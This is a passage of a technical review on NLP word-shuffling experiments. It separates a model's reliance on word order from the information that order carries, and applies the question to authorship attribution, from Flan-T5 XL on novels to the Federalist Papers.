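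Shuffled BERT still did better on every task than a classifier that averages a fixed vector for each word, which scored 56.0% on MNLI and 0 on CoLA. Neither method has the original word order, so the difference of almost 24 points on MNLI must come from something else, such as BERT's pre-training and its ability to respond to combinations of words. The language models' lead over the SVM on intact passages from novels may also come from something other than word order.

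Hessel and Schofield also used a diagnostic set that sorts examples by linguistic phenomenon. When BERT had only shuffled text, its score on double negatives fell from 31.7 to −4.3, and its score on quantifiers such as "all" and "some" fell from 61.8 to 46.1. An average over a whole task can hide losses like these. The small amount of order information on MNLI means that few of its examples depend on word order, and BERT may still get those wrong when the text is shuffled.

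Keeping the original word order can even lower accuracy. Hessel and Schofield had BERT sort medical transcripts, averaging 578 tokens, into 40 categories. It was right 30.1% of the time with intact text and 34.3% with shuffled text. A linear classifier on TF-IDF weights reached 36.2%, so a pre-trained model doesn't necessarily use words better than a classifier based on word counts, even after training on shuffled text.

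### Two ways to remove the distribution shift

In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT on intact text and shuffled only the test sentences, as Hicke and Mimno later did. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 83.7% to 65.5%, about four times the drop Hessel and Schofield found. On CoLA the score fell from 58.2 to 0.4.

They then tried to repair the shuffled sentences without using BERT. The procedure starts with a random order, cuts the sentence at three to five places, and rearranges the pieces. Another language model, GPT-2, scores each candidate, and the procedure keeps a new order if GPT-2 finds it more probable than the current one. It stops after 128 attempts in a row without improvement. The procedure never has access to the original order, so any of that order it recovers can be inferred from the words.

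BERT's accuracy on MNLI rose from 65.5% to 79.4% when it got these repaired sentences, close to the 79.8% that Hessel and Schofield obtained by retraining. Repair and retraining also gave similar accuracies on QNLI (does this sentence answer the question?), at 86.4% and 86.2%, and on SST-2 (is this film review positive?), at 86.0% and 86.7%. Because repair changes the text and retraining changes the model, their agreement is good evidence that most of the drop on MNLI and QNLI came from the unfamiliar form of the text. Whitammer and colleagues conclude that trained models need word order to perform well, but that the order itself carries little information.

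### Both measurements in one study

Comparisons between papers are a bit risky because the training runs and test sets differ. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem in an appendix to *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* by running both designs on the same tasks. They used RoBERTa, a version of BERT with an improved training procedure, and tested it on 100 random orders of every example. The last two columns below are calculated from their results before rounding, using the definitions of reliance and order information.

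| Task | Trained and tested intact | Trained intact, tested shuffled | Trained and tested shuffled | Reliance on order | Order information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 92.5 | 81.1 | 87.5 | 11.4 | 4.9 |
| MNLI | 86.1 | 68.1 | 80.0 | 18.0 | 6.1 |
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 80.8 | 86.1 | 13.0 | 7.6 |
| MRPC | 89.1 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| RTE | 73.6 | 56.7 | 59.1 | 16.9 | 14.5 |
| PAWS | 94.5 | 62.2 | 65.2 | 32.3 | 29.3 |
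| CoLA | 52.4 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 47.7 | 51.0 |

(MRPC and PAWS ask whether two sentences are paraphrases, and RTE is a small relative of MNLI. CoLA's intact score varied enormously between runs, with a standard deviation of 21 points, so its two differences are effectively equal.)

Training the model on shuffled text removes about two thirds of the drop on MNLI but only about a tenth on PAWS. This makes sense, since PAWS consists of sentence pairs with nearly the same words in different orders. Test-only results cannot reveal such differences. RTE and MNLI, for example, have almost the same reliance, 16.9 and 18.0 points, but order information is more than twice as large on RTE.

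The film review results show the pattern from the invented example in a real case. Sinha and colleagues also trained a RoBERTa without position embeddings. RoBERTa has no causal mask either, so this version gives the same answer for any word order, like an SVM. It classified 83.2% of the reviews correctly. The ordinary RoBERTa, trained on intact reviews, fell below that to 80.8% when the test reviews were scrambled, but reached 86.1% after training on scrambled reviews. A model that falls below an order-blind baseline may therefore still be able to beat it using the words alone.

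Film reviews give the cleanest comparison because each example is a single text. In the two-sentence tasks, shuffling within each sentence keeps every word in its original sentence, but a RoBERTa without position embeddings has no information about which sentence a word belongs to.

### Shuffling in pre-training

Sinha and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether BERT-like models succeed because pre-training teaches them grammar or because it teaches them which words tend to occur together. They pre-trained RoBERTa from scratch on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words within every sentence so that no word stayed in its original place. Then they fine-tuned and tested it on intact text.

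The model did surprisingly well, averaging only 3.3 points below a normally pre-trained model across the tasks measured by accuracy. Even on PAWS, it scored 89.7%, against 94.5%. With block shuffling, which kept some groups of four consecutive words together, the average gap shrank to 1.3 points. Pre-training on words drawn at random according to their frequency, which removes the information about which words share a sentence, widened the gap to 18 points.

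This result supports the claim that, for most of these tasks, a model doesn't need to have learned normal word order in pre-training. It doesn't show that word order is irrelevant to the tasks, because the model had intact text in fine-tuning and could learn about order there. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the PAWS fine-tuning text as well and tested on intact sentences, accuracy dropped from 89.7% to about 73%. Before any fine-tuning, the model had learned little grammar. Given a singular and a plural verb, it assigned the correct one a higher probability 59% of the time, compared with 91% for the normal model and 50% for guessing.

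Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, objected that much of this was due to the choice of tasks. They ran the same pre-trained models on harder tasks. On two of these, the model with shuffled pre-training was again only 1.75 points behind on average. On a group of others, including yes-or-no questions about a text and Winograd schemas, the average gap was 8.1 points. A Winograd schema asks what a pronoun refers to. If Sid explained a theory to Mark but "he couldn't convince him", a model has to work out who explained it to whom before it can decide who "he" is. Fine-tuning alone evidently did not teach the shuffled models enough about word order to do this reliably. They also found traces of the original order in the shuffled models, partly because of how the shuffling was done, so even the small gaps may not show the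 effect of removing word order completely.

Shuffled pre-training helps explain what reliance is. The model with shuffled pre-training and intact fine-tuning scored 82.6% on intact MNLI and 76.7% on shuffled MNLI, a reliance of 6 points. The model with normal pre-training had a reliance of 18 points. Both models had the same task, fine-tuning examples and architecture, so pre-training alone changed their reliance on order by a factor of three. Reliance therefore can't measure how much of the relevant information word order carries in English.

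### Usable information

Accuracy is a rather crude way to measure information, because it ignores how confident a model is. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, use a more precise definition from information theory. The usable information that an input X provides about an outcome Y is

I_V(X → Y) = min E[−log p(Y)] − min E[−log p(Y | X)]

V is a class of models, such as all those that training a particular architecture could produce, and each minimum runs over the models in V. The expression −log p is a model's loss, which is large when the model gives the true outcome a low probability, and E is the average over the data. The first term is the lowest average loss without the input, and the second is the lowest with it. In practice, researchers train one model without the input and another with it, then compare their losses on new data.

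Shannon's measure of information counts everything an ideal predictor could learn from the input with unlimited computation. O'Connor and Andreas use passwords to illustrate how this differs from usable information. The hashed (scrambled) form of a password contains nearly all the information needed to identify it, since a predictor could in principle try every possible password. No practical language model can do that, so the usable information is zero.

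For authorship, X would be a passage and Y its author. With 27 equally common authors and no passage, the best possible loss is log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model trained on intact passages has a loss of 3.00 bits and one trained on shuffled passages 3.35. An intact passage then provides 1.75 bits of usable information. Shuffling removes 0.35 of them, or 20%. This share is the counterpart of order information:

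share removed = (loss with shuffled input − loss with intact input) / (loss without input − loss with intact input)

O'Connor and Andreas applied this to next-word prediction. To find out what language models gain from text far back in a document, they left the recent text intact and altered only the 512 tokens before it. For each alteration, they trained new models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on about 103 million words of Wikipedia. One set of models never received the earlier tokens, one received them intact, and the others received them altered in both training and testing. They trained each version twice from different random starting points and averaged the results.

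Shuffling all the words of the earlier text removed 41% of its usable information for the first 256 tokens that followed it, and 84% for the next 256. Shuffling three-word blocks removed less, 31% and 50%, so a large part of the information comes from which words are next to each other. Shuffling whole sentences removed only 17% and 14%. These percentages are shares of a small benefit, since extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens improved the models' perplexity by only about 4%. The experiment did not test word order within the sentence that a model is currently predicting.

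They also ran a version in which the model was trained on normal text and given altered text only in the test. The two designs gave roughly similar results for shuffling three-word blocks but very different results for removing words. With retraining, deleting everything except nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from the earlier text slightly improved predictions further on, probably because the models had less material to overfit. Without retraining, deleting words made predictions considerably worse. From the test-time result alone, a researcher would have wrongly concluded that the function words in distant text are important.

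Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, make the same criticism of test-time experiments and also consider the amount of training data. They measure the number of bits needed to transmit all the labels in a dataset to someone who already has the texts. A model predicts the first batch of labels, trains on them, predicts the next batch, and so on. Each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. A feature of the text that helps the model learn quickly therefore reduces the total number of bits, even if the model could eventually learn to predict the labels without it.

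By this measure, word order was useful on every GLUE task Perez and colleagues examined. On MNLI, with at most 10,000 examples, models given shuffled words needed about 75% as many bits as a baseline that knew only how common each label was, while models given intact text needed 50%. That makes order look more important than the 6 points of accuracy in the study by Sinha and colleagues. The two studies use different units, and Perez and colleagues also count the early stages of learning, when a model has few examples and word order may help it a lot. However, *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) applies the definition of usable information to SNLI, a dataset similar to MNLI, and finds that word order has only a limited effect on its difficulty. How much order adds depends on the model, the task and the number of examples, so estimating its effect on authorship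 would require an experiment on authorship.

### What the novels result supports

The test by Hicke and Mimno measures how much a model relies on word order, so it supports their claim that the fine-tuned models, and Flan-T5 XL in particular, rely heavily on sequence-level information. It doesn't show how much stylistic information word order contains. Flan-T5 XL's drop below the SVM doesn't show this either, because the shuffled text was an unfamiliar kind of input only for Flan-T5 XL.

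The missing experiment is to shuffle the words in each of the 29,160 training passages, preferably in a new order for each of the ten training passes, fine-tune Flan-T5 XL on them, and test it on shuffled passages from the withheld novels. If its accuracy stayed close to the roughly 24% it reaches on intact passages, the words alone would be enough for nearly all of its success, and distribution shift would explain why it lost to the SVM. If it still did no better than the SVM, the claim that language models find style in word order would be much stronger.

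The authorship test is large enough to detect a moderate amount of order information. With 2,727 passages and an accuracy near 24%, the standard error of the difference between two independent results is a little over 1 point. The genre test has only 300 passages and a standard error of about 4 points, so it could easily miss the same amount.

Even this experiment would probably overestimate order information somewhat, because Flan-T5 XL would still have its normal pre-training. Results from Sinha and colleagues suggest how large the overestimate might be. When they used shuffled text for both fine-tuning and testing, the model with normal pre-training scored 79.2% on MRPC, and the one with shuffled pre-training scored 82.7%. On MNLI, which has a far larger training set, the two scored almost the same. A few thousand fine-tuning examples may be too few for a normally pre-trained model to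 adapt fully to shuffled text.

One could estimate this remaining loss in performance with a method from *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026), which trains models on text ranging from the original order, through local shuffling and complete irregularity, to full reversal. It chooses one rearrangement for each sentence length and applies it to all sentences of that length. This makes the text look very strange but loses almost no information, since anyone who knows the rule can undo it. If Flan-T5 XL did much worse after fine-tuning and testing on sentences rearranged by a fixed rule, the loss would have to come from the unfamiliar arrangement.

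The repair method of Whitammer and colleagues would suit the novels too, and it needs no retraining. GPT-2 would arrange the words of each shuffled passage into a probable English sentence, and the existing Flan-T5 XL would then predict the author. This would remove much of the strangeness of the shuffled text, but it would only partly replace the author's word order with a more conventional one. On Wikipedia sentences without punctuation, the repaired versions scored 51.9 on BLEU for sentences of 20 to 29 words and 31.4 for those of 40 to 49 words. BLEU measures overlap with the original in short word sequences, and 100 means identical. GPT-2 may also have memorised some of the famous novels, in which case it would restore Dickens's own sentence.

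As of early December 2026, no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured both reliance and order information on the same task. Recent studies tend to use one design at a time. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, for instance, shuffled only at test time. The closest study of authorship is *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025), which trains separate models for each of eight authors and retrains them on altered versions of the books. Models trained on only the content words were significantly worse at telling authors apart than models trained on the full text, and models trained on only the function words reliably picked up author-specific patterns for five of the eight. Because the models were trained on the altered text, distribution shift can't explain those losses. But every remaining word stayed in its place, so the study measures what kinds of words contribute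 but not what their order contributes.

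## What else changes when words are shuffled

A shuffle keeps every word in a text but makes the text very strange, which can lower a language model's accuracy for reasons that have little to do with the author's word order. It also leaves some information about the original order in place. Both effects complicate shuffling tests, which rely on the assumption that a shuffle removes word order and nothing else.

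The sentence about Mrs. Sowerberry and her lamp shows what moves. Dickens opens it with a quotation mark and "Then", and closes it with "under the counter", a full stop and another quotation mark. In the shuffled version that Hicke and Mimno print in an appendix, the last five words are

> counter." "your under the "Then

Each word keeps its punctuation and capitalisation when it moves, so the full stop now comes four words before the end, and the last word has an opening quotation mark and the capital that began the sentence. Earlier in the passage, a closing quotation mark appears before any speech has begun, and "Mrs." comes before "come" instead of "Sowerberry". Of the 23 pairs of neighbouring words in the original, only "under the" is still together.

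Shuffling a sentence leaves about one pair of neighbouring words intact on average, however long the sentence is. In a random order of n different words, each of the n − 1 original pairs has a 1/n chance of staying together in the same order, so the average number of surviving pairs is (n − 1)/n, or just under one. That is a fifth of the pairs in a five-word sentence but only 4% in a 25-word sentence, so a full shuffle disrupts long sentences much more than short ones.

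### Why unfamiliar text hurts a language model

Training adjusts a neural network to give good answers on inputs like its training data, but doesn't guarantee good answers on other inputs. Flan-T5 XL learned to name authors from intact sentences. When the words are shuffled, its attention layers combine words that don't belong together, and the later layers receive combinations unlike those they were trained on.

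Such a distribution shift can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested a network that classified 76.68% of photographs correctly. When they blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in each test photograph, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs altered the same way reached 63.53%. So about five sixths of the original drop came from the unfamiliar look of the photographs, not from the missing pixels.

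They also built an artificial dataset that shows more clearly how this happens. Each example has 16 numbers, only four of which contain any signal about the answer. All 16 contain noise from a shared source, so a linear model can use the other twelve to estimate the noise and subtract it. Deleting those twelve after training quickly lowers accuracy, even though they contain no signal. A model trained without them does as well as one trained on all 16, because it can estimate the noise from the remaining four.

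Ordinary English word order could play a similar part in recognising authors. All 27 novelists put "the" before its noun, so this habit can't help to tell them apart. But a language model may need it to work out which words belong together before it can use anything distinctive about Dickens. Shuffling would then lower the model's accuracy by removing something every author shares. Shuffling can't affect the SVM this way, because its word counts stay the same.

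Shuffling words doesn't disrupt everything inside a model. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) examined the units most closely associated with particular languages in several models. Shuffling left mostly the same units associated with each language and hardly changed their activity. Unfamiliar text probably does less damage when a task is easier, and telling Finnish from French is much easier than telling Dickens from Gissing.

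### Order that survives the shuffle

The traces of normal word order that Ravishankar and colleagues found in the shuffled RoBERTa models of Sinha and colleagues came partly from a detail of the shuffling. (The published version of their paper lists Abdou first, so later papers usually cite it under that name.)

RoBERTa's tokenizer splits less common words into pieces called subwords. Suppose it splits "Sowerberry" into "Sower" and "berry". Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them, so "berry" still came directly after "Sower" in every shuffled sentence. If they had shuffled the subwords instead, the two pieces would usually have been separated.

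Shuffling whole words keeps the tokens within each word in order, and this preserves more than spelling. To predict "berry" after "Sower", a model has to learn that the next position matters, so its position embeddings have to represent which positions are neighbours. The model can then also learn from pairs of neighbouring words that survive the shuffle by chance, which are common in short sentences.

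To test the explanation, Ravishankar and colleagues trained small RoBERTa models on 100,000 sentences from books and compared their position embeddings. In a model that has learned about distance, the similarity of two position embeddings depends on how far apart the positions are. Shuffling the words before splitting them into subwords produced this pattern clearly, with regular bands like those in the full-size models. Shuffling after the split produced a weaker pattern. The pattern disappeared when the researchers instead filled the sentences with random subwords, drawn according to their frequency in the whole corpus.

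Surprisingly, the position embeddings still developed a pattern when the subwords themselves were shuffled. The researchers attribute this to sentence length, because short and long sentences tend to contain different words. "Thank", for example, often occurs in the short formula "thank you". The thirtieth position exists only in long sentences, so the position alone is a clue to the word. The researchers tested this explanation on artificial text with no word order, drawing the words of short sentences mostly from one half of the vocabulary and those of long sentences mostly from the other. The position embeddings again developed a pattern.

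They also probed the full-size models, using a simple classifier to predict from two words' vectors which word came first in an intact sentence.

| Pre-training | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|
| Normal text | 80–82% |
| Shuffled words | 65–72% |
| Normal text, no position embeddings | 50–53% |

This is weaker evidence than the patterns in the embeddings. The sentences in the probing test were intact, so their order was available to any model with position embeddings. The result shows that the model pre-trained on shuffled text had not learned to ignore positions, which it might have done if they had been useless in training, but the model may still not have learned normal English order.

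Hicke and Mimno also shuffled whole words, so the pieces of "Sowerberry" stayed together. This is the right choice for a comparison with a classifier that counts whole words. The models could get little other information from surviving word pairs or sentence length, because all the passages have 20 to 50 words and the models had not been trained on shuffled text.

Capitals and punctuation reveal more about the original order. In the shuffled Sowerberry sentence, the capital on "Then" shows which word came first, and the full stop after "counter" shows which came last. A model fine-tuned on shuffled passages could learn to use these clues to pick out an author's favourite opening words. A repeat of the experiment with retraining should therefore remove capitals and punctuation from both the intact and the shuffled passages. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability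 in language models*, a study from March 2026, did this for the same reason.

### Grading a shuffle

That study also made it possible to vary the strength of a shuffle continuously. It uses Kendall's tau distance to measure how far a new order is from the original. This distance is the smallest number of swaps between neighbouring words needed to restore the original order, which equals the number of word pairs whose order is reversed.

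Its example is "the robot paints the cat", with the words numbered 1 to 5. The order 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 gives "robot the paints cat the". Only two pairs are out of order, words 1 and 2 and words 4 and 5, so the distance is 2. Swapping the first two words and then the last two restores the sentence. The largest possible distance for n words is n(n − 1)/2, which is 10 here, and only a complete reversal reaches it.

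The Mallows model turns this distance into a recipe for shuffling. It gives an order π the probability

P(π) = exp(−θ d(π)) / Z

where d(π) is the distance from the original order and Z is the sum of exp(−θ d) over all possible orders, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter θ sets how strongly the recipe prefers the original. At θ = 0 every order is equally likely, as in an ordinary shuffle. A large positive θ nearly always leaves the sentence alone, and a large negative one nearly always reverses it. For the robot sentence there are 120 orders, and at θ = 1 their sum Z is about 5.02.

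| Order | Sentence | Distance | Probability at θ = 0 | Probability at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | the robot paints the cat | 0 | 0.83% | 19.9% |
| 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 | robot the paints cat the | 2 | 0.83% | 2.7% |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | cat the paints robot the | 10 | 0.83% | 0.0009% |

The average distance is 5 swaps at θ = 0 and about 1.75 at θ = 1. For a 24-word sentence, the average falls more sharply, from 138 swaps at θ = 0 to about 13 at θ = 1. The shuffled Sowerberry sentence is 129 swaps from Dickens's version, which is typical of a full shuffle. Testing Flan-T5 XL at several values of θ would show whether its accuracy drops sharply after a few swaps or declines gradually.

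### What the learnability study found

*Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* applied this recipe to speeches from the European Parliament in ten languages. For each value of θ, it drew one fixed rearrangement per sentence length. This part of the study trained 1,400 small language models from scratch, each on one version of the text, and tested each model on new text with the same rearrangement. It measured surprisal, a model's average loss per token.

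In every language, surprisal rose as the word order became more irregular, and it peaked around θ = 0. Irregular text was harder for the models to learn. The cause can't be distribution shift, since each model was trained and tested on the same kind of text, or lost information, since rearranging by a fixed rule loses almost none. Part of the difficulty may come from predicting text from left to right, because the rule that applies depends on the sentence's length, which isn't available to the model until the sentence ends.

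Sentences in or near reverse order were almost as easy to learn as sentences equally close to the normal order. The typical gap was only about 6% of the increase that irregular order caused. A reversed sentence is as far from the original as possible by Kendall's measure, but all its words keep the same neighbours. Text therefore seems to be hard for these models because neighbouring words are separated, not because the order is far from the original.

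The five languages with freer word order did not differ significantly from the five with more fixed order in how much irregular order raised surprisal. In Czech, a language with free order, the subject, verb and object of "the robot paints the cat" can come in any of six orders, because the word endings show who paints whom. Statistics about vocabulary, such as how much of the text the most common words cover, predicted the models' surprisal better than freedom of word order did. Shuffling subwords instead of whole words made every language harder to predict, especially Latvian, Czech, Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian, whose words tend to have more subwords.

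Not all studies find that irregular order is harder to learn. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) trained GPT-2 models on languages altered by similar fixed rules, though at the level of tokens, and found that the models did not consistently learn the natural versions more easily.

### Local and global order

Earlier shuffling studies had already distinguished a word's neighbours from its place in the whole text. In *Local Structure Matters Most*, Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) measured the two separately, using characters instead of words. They measured global order by the average distance that characters move, as a share of the text's length, and local order by the overlap in pairs of neighbouring characters, with a maximum of 1.

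Shuffling the words of "The scholar is typesetting." into "scholar typesetting is The." moves each character by an average of 29% of the text's length but leaves the overlap at 0.92. Swapping neighbouring characters to get "heT cshlori sa typeesttnig." moves them by an average of only 4% but cuts the overlap to 0.32.

*Local Structure Matters Most* tested several kinds of network, trained on intact GLUE tasks, on 50 versions of the data with words, subwords or characters rearranged to different degrees. Scores correlated strongly with how much local order survived and only weakly with how much global order did. Shuffling all the subwords lowered scores about as much as swapping characters with their neighbours 10% of the time. The pattern also held for models that process single characters, so the breaking up of vocabulary tokens can't be the whole explanation. A follow-up, *Local Structure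 Matters Most in Most Languages* (2022), extended the result beyond English.

By this measure, though, a full shuffle of the words barely changes local order, because the characters inside each word stay together. Yet it separates nearly every pair of neighbouring words. The study therefore mainly shows that models need intact words. It can't show how much they depend on which words are next to each other, which is likely to matter more for style. It also altered only the test data, so unfamiliar input contributed to every drop in performance.

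Counting the grammatical links that survive a shuffle comes closer to measuring what a reader loses. Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Language Re-generation*, ran a parser (a program that identifies links such as the one between "dirty" and "lamp") on sentences before and after altering them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in links was 0.18 after a full shuffle, 0.36 after shuffling words only within groups of three, and 0.48 after reversing each sentence from a random point onwards. So a shuffle that moves no word by more than two places can break more grammatical links than a reversal that sends some words to the other end of the sentence. The exact figures are a bit uncertain because the parser is also a neural network, trained on normal text rather than scrambled sentences.

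### Moving only some of the words

Researchers can also vary the severity of a shuffle by choosing which words move. Feldman, Barak and Peng did this in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (March 2026) with mBERT and XLM-R, two multilingual relatives of BERT. They hid one content word in each sentence, rearranged the sentence with the blank included, and asked the model to fill in the missing word.

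They compared three rearrangements. The first shuffled all the words, the second shuffled only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and the third swapped grammatical heads with one of their dependents, such as a verb with its object. The figures below give the share of about 300 sentences per language in which XLM-R filled the blank correctly.

| Language | Intact | All words shuffled | Content words shuffled | Heads and dependents swapped |
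|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.3% | 0.6% | 16.6% | 7.9% |
| German | 33.8% | 1.3% | 19.5% | 16.8% |
| Spanish | 33.8% | 1.3% | 17.5% | 10.0% |
| Russian | 29.3% | 1.3% | 14.7% | 7.8% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 11.0% |

Feldman and colleagues conclude that word order is the dominant cue for these models. They think head swaps have a milder effect in German because its word endings and function words partly make up for the lost word order. But the swaps moved 46% of the words in English and only 34% in German, so the German sentences were also less scrambled. Shuffling content words moved 16% of the words in English and 17% in German, so the difference between the effects of head swaps and content-word shuffles partly reflects how many words each moved.

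The full-shuffling column has another problem, a floor effect. Accuracy can't go below zero, so when it is close to zero, differences between languages or conditions mean very little. The gap between 0.6% in English and 1.3% in Russian is about two sentences in 300.

Floor effects can also produce misleading results. To see how word order and word endings interact, Feldman and colleagues replaced every word with its dictionary form, so that "books" became "book". In German, this lowered XLM-R's score by 18.8 points, and full shuffling lowered it by 32.5. Those losses add up to 51.3 points, but the score could fall by only 33.8, and applying both changes lowered it by 33. The floor alone could explain why the combined loss was smaller than the sum, so the result doesn't establish that order and endings supply much of the same information. Feldman and colleagues warn about this, and moved their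 Turkish results to an appendix because accuracy was close to zero even on intact text.

They also say that scrambling mixes two effects, the loss of word order and the loss of well-formed sentences. The Russian result suggests that the second matters. Russian marks many grammatical relations with word endings, which survive a shuffle, yet accuracy collapsed as completely as it did in English. Either the models make little use of the endings, or they can't use them in text this strange.

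### Controls for unfamiliarity

Retraining on shuffled text is the most direct control, but the retrained model is no longer the one that researchers wanted to understand. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) points out this drawback for similar experiments and describes an alternative, which is to include altered examples in the original training. For the novels, this would mean fine-tuning one copy of Flan-T5 XL on both intact and shuffled passages and testing it on both. The difference in accuracy would then come from a single model trained on both kinds of text.

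Hooker and colleagues discuss another limit of retraining. If a retrained model does as well as the original, the removed feature may have been useless, or it may have duplicated something still there. For instance, a writer's fondness for long descriptions could show in both the arrangement and the number of adjectives. Flan-T5 XL might use the arrangement when it is available and the number when it isn't. Hooker and colleagues also trained five networks for every condition because results vary between training runs.

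Block shuffling keeps some neighbouring words together. If the Sowerberry sentence moves in eight blocks of three words, at least 16 of its 23 neighbouring pairs survive. Larger blocks preserve more order but also make the text less strange, so block shuffling at test time can't separate the effect of word order from the effect of unfamiliarity. Adding retraining at each block size can separate them, because the gap between the models with and without retraining measures how much unfamiliarity hurts performance at that size.

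O'Connor and Andreas used this combination on the distant context of a language model. When they retrained the model, shuffling the words inside each block of three removed 14% of the information it could use to predict the next 256 tokens. Shuffling the blocks within each sentence removed 16%. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (2025) chose its blocks by grammar instead of length. To test whether the number of noun phrases around a verb helps a model learn what the verb means, it trained some models on text with all the words shuffled and others on shuffled text that kept noun phrases whole.

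A third kind of control changes the order but keeps the sentence grammatical. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, used pairs such as "The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef", which describes an unlikely event but is still well-formed. In the early layers of BERT and GPT-2, the vectors for "chef" and "onion" depended mostly on the words themselves, but in later layers word order was crucial. *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* (2025) made less drastic changes. It trained models on text with constructions like "gave her the book" and "gave the book to her" exchanged, and on text with the phrases of each sentence sorted by length.

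A test of style could change "said Mrs. Sowerberry" to "Mrs. Sowerberry said", or "a dim and dirty lamp" to "a dirty and dim lamp". The word counts, and therefore the SVM's answers, would stay the same, and the sentences would still be ordinary English. If Flan-T5 XL became less accurate on thousands of passages with such changes, unfamiliar text would be an unlikely explanation, and the case that the model uses the author's own arrangement of words would be much stronger. If its accuracy didn't change, that would be evidence only against its use of the particular habits that the changes removed. Dickens's longer rhythms, such as the way he strings clauses together with semicolons, would need a separate test.

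## How much of style is word choice and how much is arrangement

Shuffling a text does not always hide its author. In *What's in a prompt?*, Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that told George Eliot from Virginia Woolf 97% of the time on passages with shuffled tokens. In the experiment on novels, however, shuffling made Flan-T5 XL perform worse than a classifier that only counts words. These results may be compatible, because the two studies used different amounts of text, numbers of authors and kinds of training, and may have measured different parts of style.

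Style here means a regular pattern in how a writer chooses between ways of saying something. A single "upon" where most people would write "on" means little, but a writer who prefers "upon" in essay after essay has a stylistic habit. Only some of these choices change how often each word appears.

| Kind of choice | One way | Another way | Do the word counts differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice | She began to weep | She began to cry | Yes |
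| Function-word habit | He relied on her | He relied upon her | Yes |
| Punctuation | It was late; she left | It was late. She left | No |
| Syntax, active or passive | Oliver lit the lamp | The lamp was lit by Oliver | Yes |
| Syntax, inversion | She had seldom cried | Seldom had she cried | No |

Word counts reflect some syntax as well as vocabulary. A writer who often uses the passive will use "was" and "by" more, and one who often uses relative clauses will use "which" more. So when a classifier succeeds with word counts alone, syntax may still be part of the reason. Shuffling removes only the habits that don't change the counts, such as inverting word order.

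### Word counts and the Federalist Papers

The most famous success of word counting concerns the Federalist Papers, 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the proposed US Constitution. All appeared under one pseudonym, and Hamilton and Madison left conflicting lists of who wrote what, with 12 essays in dispute. The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace studied the authorship question in 1963. Jeong and Rockova, who review their method, point out that a simple measure such as average sentence length can't distinguish Hamilton from Madison.

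Mosteller and Wallace looked for words that each man used at a steady rate whatever his subject. "War" is a poor choice, because its frequency depends on whether an essay is about war. They ended up with 30 words, mostly function words, and estimated how often each man used them. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that Hamilton rather than Madison wrote an essay:

odds after counting = odds before counting × P(counts | Hamilton) / P(counts | Madison)

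If the words are independent, the last ratio is the product of one ratio for each word, so 30 weak clues can combine into a strong one.

Hamilton's liking for "upon" is the best-known clue. Suppose he used it about 3 times per 1,000 words and Madison 0.2 times. A 2,000-word essay would then contain an average of 6 if Hamilton wrote it and 0.4 if Madison did. Under the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, the probability that the essay contains no "upon" is e^(−6), or 0.25%, for Hamilton and e^(−0.4), or 67%, for Madison. Madison is therefore about 270 times as likely as Hamilton to write an essay of that length without the word. For a 25-word sentence without it, the ratio is only 1.07.

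Mosteller and Wallace found that the Poisson distribution fitted some words badly, because a writer uses a word at different rates in different essays. They also used the negative binomial distribution, which has the same mean μ but a larger variance, μ(1 + μ/κ). A smaller κ means the rate varies more. With κ = 2 for both men, the ratio for the essay without an "upon" falls from 270 to 11, so one word is no longer enough to identify the writer, though several together can be.

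They concluded that Madison wrote all 12 disputed essays, though the evidence was weaker for two that contain few of the marker words. The task suited word counts well. There were only two serious candidates, both had left plenty of undisputed essays on similar subjects, and each disputed text was a whole essay. (By Jeong and Rockova's count, the 85 essays contain 5,738 sentences, or about 67 each.)

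Jeong and Rockova also tested whether language models do better on the same essays. They used the 65 essays with a known single author, 51 by Hamilton and 14 by Madison, and predicted the author of each with a simple classifier trained on the other 64. The classifier's input was either word counts or the averaged token vectors of a language model without fine-tuning. The table shows the squared error of the predicted probability (lower is better).

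| Input to the classifier | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Counts of 145 words from Mosteller and Wallace | 0.049 |
| Counts of all words | 0.113 |
| RoBERTa vectors | 0.120 |
| BERT vectors | 0.128 |
| Llama 3 vectors | 0.174 |

A classifier that ignored the text and always gave Madison a probability equal to his share of the other 64 essays would also have an error of about 0.174. So the classifier using Llama 3's vectors got essentially nothing useful from them, even though Llama 3 had access to word order, which the counts leave out.

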